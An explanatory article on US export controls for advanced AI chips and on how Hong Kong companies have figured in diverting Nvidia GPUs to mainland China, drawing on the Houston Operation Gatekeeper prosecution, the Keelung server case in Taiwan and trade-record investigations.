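# Hong Kong companies and the diversion of AI chips to mainland China

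## How US export controls on AI chips apply to Hong Kong

The United States requires a licence to send its most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and it treats Hong Kong as part of China for this purpose. Hong Kong, a former British colony, became a Special Administrative Region of China in 1997 and still runs its own customs service, company registry and currency. Companies registered there appear repeatedly in US prosecutions and press investigations of chips bound for the mainland. Export-control officials use the term "diversion" for sending a controlled item to a user, use or place other than the one declared or licensed.

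The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), the type most used to train and run AI models. Nvidia designs most of them, and AMD is its main American rival. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. The controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on goods and technology with both civil and military uses.

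### Which chips need a licence

BIS introduced its first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022 and tightened them on 17 October 2023. They are meant to keep China from getting high-end chips that matter for military advantage, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025).

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if its processing speed, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, reached 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both thresholds. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, close copies whose slower links put them outside the rule.

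The 2023 rule dropped the link test and relies on total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of those operations. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The density test stops buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many small, dense chips. A lower band, starting at a TPP of 2,400 for most designs, covers chips near these limits.

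Nvidia designed the H20 to avoid this rule too, with a TPP of about 2,370, just under the lower band. The Trump administration stopped H20 exports anyway in April 2025, then reversed itself three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). By then, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. The Chinese authorities later restricted imports of the chip.

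Until the end of 2025, BIS reviewed applications for the stronger chips under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless there was a strong reason to agree. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, with the US government taking a 25 per cent fee, the South China Morning Post reported. The rule implementing this (Federal Register, 2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It moved a chip to case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second and it was already on sale in the United States. The main chips compare roughly as follows, based on calculations from the makers' published specifications.

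| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review of exports from the US to China, including Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

Case-by-case review comes with conditions. The exporter must certify that the shipments will not delay chips for American customers, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The ultimate consignee (the party that receives the goods at the end of the transaction) must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users with headquarters or a parent company in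 China. A company with its own data centre can meet these terms, but a middleman who buys chips to resell would struggle to do so.

The easier review also covers only exports from the United States. If an H200 is already in Singapore or Taiwan, the Federal Register text keeps the presumption of denial for sending it on to China, and so to Hong Kong.

Licences have led to few reported deliveries. BIS approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to congressional records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The entries in the records, which are dated 11 May, are marked "Approved, not shipped". Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress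 in July that "very few" H200s had gone to the mainland and Hong Kong. The Chinese government was also deciding on imports case by case, and James (2026) reported in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that ByteDance and Tencent were getting limited numbers.

Nvidia's sales to China of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, then rose sharply, reaching $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). There was never a comparable opening for the newer Blackwell generation, so as of late 2026 mainland buyers have no realistic licensed route to obtain Blackwell chips on the mainland. A licensed route for H200s still exists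 on paper, but Nvidia is not using it.

### Why the rules follow a chip after its first sale

US law attaches the licence requirement to the item, so it can still apply after the first sale. Otherwise, a buyer in any unrestricted country could take delivery and send the goods on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports from the United States, re-exports (sending an item that is subject to US rules from one foreign country to another) and transfers to a new user within one foreign country.

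Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, but US export controls still apply to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with US technology or software. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the rule's advanced-computing version in a rule of November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If a Malaysian company buys a server that a Taiwanese factory built around eight H100s, and a freight forwarder flies it to Hong Kong, that shipment needs a US licence even if no American takes part in it.

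Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the chip controls are based on the assumption that someone can check who is using a chip after its sale and can detect diversion through third countries, but that they provide no means of doing either.

### Hong Kong's status under US export law

For most of the years after 1997, the United States treated Hong Kong as a separate export destination, with lighter licensing requirements than those for the mainland. The United States-Hong Kong Policy Act of 1992 provided for this on the understanding that Hong Kong would govern itself in trade matters.

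The United States stopped treating Hong Kong separately from mainland China under its export controls in 2020. On 27 May the Secretary of State certified to Congress that Hong Kong no longer warranted separate treatment, and in June China imposed national security legislation on the territory. BIS suspended Hong Kong's preferential licence exceptions on 30 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 13936 on 14 July, and on 23 December BIS deleted Hong Kong from the EAR's list of destinations. BIS said in *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020) that it acted because the new legislation undermined Hong Kong's autonomy and so raised the risk that sensitive technology would leak to unauthorised users in China. It wrote that the US government could "no longer distinguish" between exporting controlled items to Hong Kong and to the mainland.

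Licence requirements for China have applied to Hong Kong ever since. Hong Kong is also in Country Group D:5, the EAR's group of countries under a US arms embargo, which matters for the headquarters rule described below. Because the change came almost two years before the first AI chip controls, those controls never had a Hong Kong exemption. Someone who ships an H100 to Hong Kong without a required licence has broken the EAR when the chip arrives, whether or not it later goes to mainland China. Prosecutors in Taiwan investigating three people on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia servers to China likewise said in a statement that US restrictions blocked such exports to mainland China, Macao and Hong Kong (Associated Press, 2026).

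Some paperwork for Hong Kong still differs from that for mainland China. BIS kept a few references to Hong Kong in the regulations because the territory still operates separate customs and export-control systems. An exporter may have to enter "Hong Kong" as the destination in the US electronic filing system, though the filing rules for China apply. Licence applicants shipping to Hong Kong do not need the end-user statement that the Chinese government issues for mainland buyers, although BIS may ask for similar documents in individual cases.

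### The headquarters rule and the guidance of May 2026

Treating Hong Kong as China does little to control chips that a Hong Kong company receives in Malaysia. For such cases, BIS relies on a rule in force since 17 November 2023. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company takes delivery.

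In January 2025 BIS folded the headquarters requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme's new requirements, and for the next year some exporters evidently wondered whether the older headquarters requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026 BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it had not. The guidance let bona fide data-centre operators keep using the items they already had until further notice. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), published on 17 June, confirmed that the guidance also covers products that contain the chips, in practice servers. It is unclear how many chips went to Chinese companies' foreign offices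 in the intervening year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

Under the rule, a firm run from Kowloon counts as a Chinese company when it orders servers for delivery in Singapore, even if all its owners live in Hong Kong. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen group also counts as Chinese, even if a Hong Kong holding company sits between the subsidiary and its parent. Oddly, a Hong Kong company that wants H200s shipped from the United States gets case-by-case review if the delivery is to Hong Kong, but faces the presumption of denial if it is to Malaysia.

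These rules put a heavy burden on the seller. A legal commentary on Mondaq advises exporters to establish where the end user and its ultimate parent are headquartered before shipment, because the customer's address and the immediate buyer's headquarters are not enough to determine whether the controls apply. This is much harder for a new private company than for a subsidiary of Alibaba.

On 19 November 2026, BIS issued a rule that formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes these countries as presenting a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also covers chips for data centres that rent computing power above a combined TPP of 12 million,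 or about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists alters the review policy for the H200.

### What Hong Kong offers an intermediary

Hong Kong attracts chip smugglers for mostly the same reasons it attracts merchants in general. It is a free port with no general import tariff, and it is a separate customs territory from the mainland, so goods can arrive, change hands and leave without passing through mainland customs. Large volumes of electronics are lawfully transshipped (sent through Hong Kong on the way to another destination) every day, so a few crates of servers do not stand out.

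Hong Kong companies are cheap and quick to form. They need only one director and one shareholder, neither of whom has to live there, and the minimum capital is negligible. A nominee can hold the shares or serve as director on someone else's behalf. Companies must keep a register of the people who really control them. Law enforcement officers can inspect it but the public cannot, so an American salesperson checking a new customer may find only the nominee's name.

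Money also moves easily through Hong Kong. The territory has no exchange controls, its currency is pegged to the US dollar, and its banks routinely handle dollar payments, whereas a mainland company must work within China's capital controls. A supplier in Texas or Taipei sees nothing unusual in a transfer from a Hong Kong bank. Hong Kong also shares a land border with Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics trade, which goods can reach by road within hours. Hong Kong officials enforce the territory's own trade controls at that border, but not American ones.

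### Buyer, payer, consignee, reseller

When AI hardware is sold "through Hong Kong", a Hong Kong company may play one or more of four roles. It may be the buyer named on the purchase order, or the payer, which sends the money for another company's order. It may be the consignee, which the shipping papers name as the receiver of the goods but which need not be the final user. Or it may be a reseller, which takes ownership of the hardware and sells it on.

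Evidence of one role does not prove another. A bank record of a payment from Hong Kong does not show the route of the shipment, which may have gone from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to the mainland without passing through Hong Kong. An air waybill naming a Hong Kong consignee shows an intended destination, but not who paid or who the final recipient was. The EAR's list of parties to a licensed transaction includes the purchaser, the intermediate and ultimate consignees and the end user, but has no separate entry for a third party who only pays.

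A shell company has little or no staff, premises or business of its own, so a large order for AI servers from one should make the seller ask who is behind it. A trading firm buys goods to resell and has employees, perhaps a warehouse, and years of ordinary invoices, so its order looks like normal business. The firm may also have been deceived about where the goods would end up, which is harder to believe of a shell set up for a single purchase.

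Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, which Epoch AI note in explaining why the grey market there is so robust. Dealers can advertise and buyers can shop around, although the Chinese government has its own restrictions on importing the H20 and H200. US law still forbids the unlicensed transfer, but American investigators cannot search sellers' premises on the mainland. They have to focus on people and companies earlier in the supply chain who are within reach of a US court, and build cases from their purchase orders, payments and shipping papers.

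## Fortune Global and the Nvidia orders placed through a Texas company

The best-documented case of a Hong Kong company buying smuggled AI chips is Operation Gatekeeper, which US prosecutors announced in Houston on 8 December 2025. Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics firm, bought through a Texas middleman, Alan Hao Hsu, who bought from Lenovo, the computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina.

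Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty, so all claims below about their conduct are allegations. Most come from the affidavits of two BIS special agents, O'Neill's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Gong and Fox's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Yuan, which had to show only probable cause. The affidavits refer to a "Hong Kong Logistics Company" and a "Shenzhen Technology Company". Court papers filed in February 2026 identified the first as Fortune Global, and The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, identified the second as Shengda Global Service Technology.

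### The first order

Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014 and left it dormant for a decade. In October 2024 he began using it to buy controlled chips, working from a vacant office suite with a fake address, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Nicholas Ganjei, the US Attorney in Houston, called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", KEDT (2025) reported. By May 2025 the company had ordered or tried to order a little over 7,000 H100 and H200 GPUs, worth $160.8 million, and had paid $53 million.

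The first order, in October 2024, was for 60 H100 baseboards (circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs) and cost $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States. The real buyer was a Shenzhen company that prosecutors did not name. Hsu travelled to North Carolina on 12 November to inspect the boards, then described them in the shipping papers as "Computer Servers". A courier collected them from Lenovo's distribution centre and took them to New York, then flew them to Singapore on 25 November and from there to Hong Kong.

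Hsu had acknowledged in writing that such goods could not leave the country without a licence, and he never obtained one. The export was therefore illegal even if the boards stayed in Hong Kong. None of the published accounts names the consignee in Hong Kong or connects Fortune Global to this order.

### Fortune Global's $1.5 million

Hsu's second purchase was five times larger, and this time the customer was Fortune Global. On 15 January 2025 Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a 2.7 per cent deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards.

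| | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| Baseboards | 60 | 300 |
| GPUs | 480 H100 (at eight per board) | 800 H100 and 1,600 H200 |
| Price | $10.8 million | $55.6 million |
| Average price per GPU | $22,500 | about $23,200 |
| End user Hsu named to Lenovo | A US company | An AI company in Thailand |
| Actual buyer | Unnamed Shenzhen company | Fortune Global |
| Outcome | Flown to Singapore, then Hong Kong | BIS detained the first 32 boards in Atlanta |

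If Lenovo charged the same price for an H100 in both orders, the 800 H100s in the second order cost $18 million and the H200s cost $23,500 each. Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips resell for perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At that markup, the 2,400 GPUs would have sold for between $83 million and $111 million. The price Fortune Global had agreed to pay Hsu is not public.

It is also unclear how Hsu was going to pay the other 97 per cent. He and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that began in China, and Fortune Global's $1.5 million is about 3 per cent of that. Much of the rest reached him through bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. Fox wrote that Fortune Global sent "at least" $1.5 million directly and that other money came from mainland companies through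 front companies. Fortune Global may therefore have paid more than investigators have traced to it, but there is no public evidence of a second payment to Hsu.

Thailand was a convenient location for the fictitious customer because BIS did not then require a licence for ordinary sales there. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, starting with 32 baseboards (256 GPUs) worth about $5.9 million at the average price. On 24 February 2025, BIS agents stopped those boards in Atlanta as Hsu tried to export them. According to CyberScoop, the shipping information was wrong and misclassified the goods.

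On 14 March, less than three weeks after the detention, Hsu scheduled another pickup at Lenovo's distribution centre. The GPUs reached a New York warehouse the next day, and the logistics company there told agents that it was handling them for a freight firm in mainland China. Fox alleges that Hsu bought these GPUs on Fortune Global's behalf.

### New labels and a bill of lading

The freight firm's orders to the warehouse typically gave the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets, but not their contents. Before each batch left, the firm sent "engineers", supposedly to test the goods.

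Gong, who owns a small technology company in Brooklyn, hired these engineers to disguise the hardware, according to O'Neill. They received instructions in a Chinese-language chat group whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". The labels carried the brand name SANDKYAN, which agents could not trace to any real company. One member of the group said each GPU needed two labels, one over the barcode and one over the Nvidia trademark. On 29 April another member reported finishing 60 units, which O'Neill takes to mean baseboards. One worker later told agents that Gong had never said what the labels were for, but the worker had seen videos about the export ban and suspected "it was not a good thing".

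From 12 March, a New York shipping company declared a series of exports to an air freight facility near Toronto's airport as "adapters" that needed no licence. Its employees told agents that someone in Hong Kong was directing the shipments. The filings named a Colorado company as the exporter, but its address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it.

Among the shipping company's papers for 11 to 16 March, agents found a bill of lading for three pallets that listed Fortune Global as both intermediate and ultimate consignee. The invoice listed 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group". Both agents believe these were Nvidia GPUs and that they went to Hong Kong. This is the most direct evidence that anyone shipped chips to Fortune Global, but it depends on the invoice description being false, since agents found the papers in May, two months after the shipment. Neither agent says these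 23 pieces came from Hsu.

It is also uncertain how much of Hsu's own hardware reached China. Epoch AI, relying on the plea agreement, counts 1,776 H100s that are believed to have arrived. These would have cost about $40 million at the price of the first order, while prosecutors' own estimate is about $50 million, Covering Katy News reported. The 480 GPUs in the first order are only about a quarter of Epoch AI's count. Fox mentions other shipments through Singapore and Malaysia but gives few details.

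### A ransom paid to the government

On 10 May 2025, BIS agents received information about pallets of Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent who spoke Mandarin went there two days later and watched two men sticking on SANDKYAN labels. One of the men told him the new labels were for "export purposes". The next day, agents took all the GPUs away.

The owners thought the undercover agent had stolen the goods. On 20 May a man whom The Wire China describes as affiliated with Fortune Global contacted the agent, and he eventually offered $1 million for their return if his side could inspect them first. Six inspectors came on 27 May, opened every box and checked the contents against a list while agents watched. The man then reported that he had wired the $1 million to a Houston bank account set up by the government. He had said earlier that a company in the United States would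 send the money, and he had asked the agent for a fictitious invoice to justify the payment. Three trucks arrived for the goods the following morning, and BIS agents detained everything.

They had 91 H200 baseboards (728 GPUs), 20 A100 baseboards, 31 Supermicro servers, 14 boxes of loose H200s and 23 baseboards they could not identify because of the altered labels. Fox valued the hardware at about $30.3 million, so the ransom was about 3 per cent of its value.

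Little in the warehouse linked this hardware to Hsu. Two bills of lading named a Massachusetts retailer as the seller, and an invoice for 100 H200s named an Australian buyer. The hardware is connected to his purchases because the same logistics company had stored GPUs for him in March, and Fortune Global was allegedly the customer for both. The Justice Department also says that Gong and Yuan "independently conspired" with employees of the Hong Kong and Shenzhen companies. Hsu was evidently not Fortune Global's only source, and both agents date Fortune Global's part in the conspiracy to November 2023, almost a year before Hao Global bought its first chip.

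Yuan runs Asiacom Americas, the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company whose customers include Alibaba and Tencent. Fox alleges that he joined the conspiracy on 21 May, when a manager at the parent company added him to a chat about recovering the goods. In the chat, a colleague called Fortune Global a "best friend" of the firm. Yuan supplied the inspectors, at least four of them his employees, and allegedly agreed that they should not mention China.

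After the detention, members of the group worked on a purchase history to show BIS that named Asiacom Americas as the customer. One planning document called the Colorado company they might name as the seller a shell that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS", and suggested building it a simple website. In his messages, Yuan asked for a reply "based on the facts", but he also warned that changes to the documents would look obvious. Fox reads the warning as proof that Yuan knew his company was not the real customer.

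The government had already held the New Jersey hardware for a week when Yuan allegedly joined. Fox also accuses him over a separate batch of 85 A100s, worth about $663,000, which Asiacom Americas stored in its Virginia office for Fortune Global. An employee who was cooperating with agents removed the Nvidia labels there. He told the agents that Yuan had not wanted fake labels added because he feared they would look suspicious. Hundreds of SANDKYAN labels nevertheless arrived at the office in a parcel from Hong Kong. The GPUs went to New Jersey, where their destination was listed first as Germany and then as Taiwan. BIS stopped them before they left the country.

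### Who controlled Fortune Global

Fortune Global dates from 2020, and on paper a person named Wang Lei owns all of it. The Wire China found no shareholding linking the company to Shengda, which describes itself as a "one stop" data-centre logistics company with outlets in ten countries.

Other evidence does connect the two companies. Someone registered Fortune Global's website with a Shengda email address, and one of Fortune Global's suppliers described the company as a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings. Fox cites public financial records that place Fortune Global in Shengda's corporate network, though these may be the same filings. He also says that a Shengda employee represented Fortune Global in the ransom talks and was named on the shipping documents for the exports to Canada. Shengda did not reply when The Wire China emailed it for comment, but Fortune Global's website and Shengda's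 English one then went offline.

The supplier's filings are probably the strongest of these, because the supplier had no obvious reason to invent a parent company for its customer. The email address could mean only that the companies shared office staff. Together, the evidence makes it likely that Shengda controlled Fortune Global and that Wang Lei held the shares for it, but no court has ruled on this. Who controlled Fortune Global doesn't affect whether Hsu needed a licence, but it matters for finding out who wanted the chips.

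Fox calls Fortune Global the "ultimate customer" for some of the GPUs, but a freight company has little use for hundreds of H200s. Neither Fox nor O'Neill names a final user. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that a scheme of this size could not supply a cluster for training the most advanced models, but that this many chips might go to research institutes or military users. Nvidia disputes the suggestion of military use and told the magazine that China has more than enough domestic chips for that purpose.

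### Lenovo, Nvidia and the checks on Hsu

Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. It also said it has a rigorous compliance programme and had fully cooperated with the authorities. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the smuggling, and Hsu's guilty plea supports its claim that he deceived the company.

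That description fits the first order better than the second. Hsu collected both in North Carolina, but he had told Lenovo that the second was for a company in Thailand, so Lenovo believed those chips were going abroad. Hao Global had also done no business for ten years, and it named end users in two different countries within about three months. A visit to its office would have raised doubts. How far Lenovo looked into any of this is not public, and neither agent says whether Lenovo knew of the Atlanta detention when it released more GPUs in March.

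Other sellers have been harder to persuade. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two US citizens charged* describes a separate case in which the defendants allegedly tried to order 500 servers in April 2024 for a company in Thailand and signed a certificate naming it as the end user. That deal fell through, as an earlier one had in October 2023.

Nvidia said that it sells mainly to well-known partners who work with it to comply with the export rules, and that it acts with them when it learns of a violation. It called building data centres from smuggled products "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", partly because it refuses to support or repair restricted hardware. Fortune Global's side evidently still valued the hardware, since it paid $1 million to get it back. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that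 Nvidia could do everything right and still be unable to prevent a sale like this if the server builder failed to check its customer.

### Where the prosecutions stand

Hsu faces up to ten years in prison on the smuggling charge and has agreed to cooperate, which could shorten his sentence. The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026, but no report of the outcome has emerged. If convicted, Yuan faces up to 20 years and Gong up to ten.

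Yuan and Gong were due to stand trial together on 15 June 2026. Trump had made his announcement on H200 sales within hours of the Justice Department publicising the charges, and lawyers for one of the two men argued that records of the president's dealings with Nvidia and China might help prove their client's innocence. Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material, and had earlier indicated that a refusal would justify dismissing the case, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Prosecutors answered that nobody had a licence for these chips in 2025, whatever the president decided later. Their argument is stronger, since even the 2026 policy requires a licence for every sale. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported that Hoyt withdrew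 the demand and delayed the trial on the evening of 15 June.

The Houston case is also one of the five chip prosecutions covered in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), published on 1 December. The article mentions a decision excluding key evidence in one of the five but does not identify the case. It is probably not Hoyt's June ruling, which concerned what prosecutors had to disclose, not what a jury may hear.

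Fortune Global, Wang Lei and Shengda were not among the defendants when the Justice Department announced the case, although both agents call Fortune Global a conspirator. No later charge against Fortune Global has come to light. BIS could also put the company on its Entity List, which names foreign parties and addresses to which US-controlled items may not be sent without a licence. Neither the agents nor The Wire China mentions such a listing, though that does not rule one out.

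## Other shipments traced through Hong Kong, and the size of the flow

Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, charged nine people on 24 August 2026 over an order for 130 servers that Supermicro, a Californian company, built with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell GPU. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports the prosecutors' allegation that 74 of the servers reached mainland China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. They say the Taiwanese authorities seized the other 56. Servers of this type normally hold eight GPUs, so the eight allegedly sent through Hong Kong would have contained 64.

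### How the order passed Nvidia's and Supermicro's checks

Nvidia and Supermicro restrict who can buy B300 servers, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). A buyer must be on Nvidia's whitelist, must document the end user and end use, and may not resell the servers. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both companies must also inspect the site.

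The buyer was Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server dealer. The two men who ran it had got the company onto the whitelist by means that prosecutors have not disclosed, and in February 2025 they allegedly decided to resell servers for profit. Chief Telecom, which rents out data-centre space, did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for 130 servers. The defendants allegedly knew this and hid it. A distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office then asked Nvidia to approve the order, saying the required verification was complete, and Supermicro agreed to sell.

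An honest inspection would probably have exposed the shortage of power. But Nvidia relied on its own manager's word that the checks were complete, and one of Chief Telecom's project managers is also among the accused. The alleged deception in Keelung began inside the companies that were supposed to do the checking, whereas Hsu, in the Houston case, had to deceive Lenovo from outside. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, calls the Keelung case the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports.

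Flying Tiger's original customer could not pay, and only two servers had arrived by then. The chief executive of Albatron Technology, a Supermicro distributor, allegedly found a Chinese buyer instead. A second sale, of 64 servers, followed through a Supermicro sales manager and the head of a trading company. These 66 servers went to China directly or through Indonesia. The eight that passed through Hong Kong came from a third sale, also of 64 servers. A company that some of the defendants had set up in Japan helped move those eight. Flying Tiger's chief, who is still at large, allegedly received more than $21.2 million from the 74 completed resales, or about $286,000 per server.

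Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Supermicro said its cooperation had led to the arrest of two former employees.

The main charges are forgery and breach of trust, probably because Taiwanese courts apply Taiwanese law, under which breaking an American licence rule is not in itself a crime. Taiwan has its own export controls, but the charges Focus Taiwan lists do not include violating them. Breach of trust covers employees who betray their employer's interests for gain, and forgery covers the false paperwork. Under these charges, Nvidia and Supermicro are the victims. The charges also limit the punishment. Prosecutors want the maximum of five years for four defendants, including the Nvidia manager, whereas conspiring to violate US export controls carries up to 20 years. Three defendants are also charged with aggravated breach of trust under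 securities law, over about NT$39 million that allegedly left Albatron through false invoices.

Prosecutors have lowered their count of the servers sent to Hong Kong. When they detained three suspects in May, they said "more than 10" had gone there via a third location, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*. They did not yet know whether the servers had continued to the mainland. By August, they put the number at eight and said all had reached the mainland.

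Neither report explains the change, but the number of seized servers rose from 50 to 56 over the same period. If all 50 came from the third sale, 14 of its 64 servers were unaccounted for in May, which fits "more than 10". Investigators probably found six more in Taiwan.

In May, prosecutors also said the buyers came from China, Hong Kong and Macau. Neither report identifies a Hong Kong company, so it is unclear whether anyone there bought the eight servers, received them for someone else or only handled the freight.

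### Traders and trade records

In 2024, a trader showed New York Times reporters evidence that a much larger shipment, of more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, had gone from Hong Kong to the mainland that April. The chips were worth $103 million, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*. The shipment had roughly 30 times as many chips as the Keelung servers that passed through Hong Kong. The trader may have exaggerated to impress, but had little reason to hide a business that is legal on the mainland. Other traders told the reporters that customers often ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time.

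The Times also found that more than a dozen Chinese state organisations had bought banned chips, some for military research. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 12 state-affiliated buyers for the newspaper by searching over 100,000 procurement documents. Such documents can name a buyer without showing how the chips reached it, and no published evidence connects these buyers to the Hong Kong shipment.

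Trade records are better evidence of routes. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner found that Etron Vietnam sent eight A100s to ELB International in Hong Kong around July 2024 and another 16 around October. ELB, founded in 2019, is reportedly a subsidiary of Suzhou Etron Technologies, a Shanghai-listed electronics manufacturer for which it buys components and develops overseas markets. Etron Vietnam also appears to belong to the Etron group, because a trade association links it to the group's website.

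All Eyes on Wagner presents this as a way of getting chips back into China. The records stop in Hong Kong, though, and the onward journey is a reasonable inference from ELB's ownership and its purpose, which is procurement for a manufacturer in Suzhou. The delivery to Hong Kong needed a US licence whether or not the chips went on to the mainland. If Etron Vietnam's ultimate parent is in Suzhou, the headquarters rule required a licence even for a delivery to Vietnam.

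In a wider search, C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, roughly the price of one server. The published summary does not separate Hong Kong from China in this total. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips, because it counted only those explicitly mentioned in the documents.

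A customs record shows what a named sender declared to a named consignee, and when, but not what was in the boxes. One Malaysian consignment to Chengdu was labelled "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100", a product that does not exist, since GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming cards. The exporter of record was a freight forwarder, so the supplier remains unknown. Another entry, "A100 GPU baseboard", could mean up to eight GPUs.

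Careful smugglers are also less likely to appear in these records. The Keelung suspects allegedly mislabeled their goods and declared a destination in Northeast Asia, presumably Japan. A search of Taiwanese export data for Nvidia servers bound for Hong Kong would have missed these goods, just as a search for GPUs would have missed the "adapters" shipped from New York to Toronto. Trade data therefore mainly captures sellers who describe their goods honestly, perhaps because they do not know the rules or do not expect anyone to look.

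There is very little evidence about AMD's chips. None of the documented Hong Kong shipments involves them, and every chip model in Epoch AI's table of smuggling cases is Nvidia's. Nvidia's larger market share probably explains much of this. Investigators have also mostly looked for Nvidia products, as C4ADS and All Eyes on Wagner both did, so they could easily have missed an AMD shipment.

### The larger American cases

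Hong Kong does not appear in the published accounts of the two largest prosecutions. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company place orders as though it were the end user. The servers typically went from the United States to Taiwan and then to this company, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

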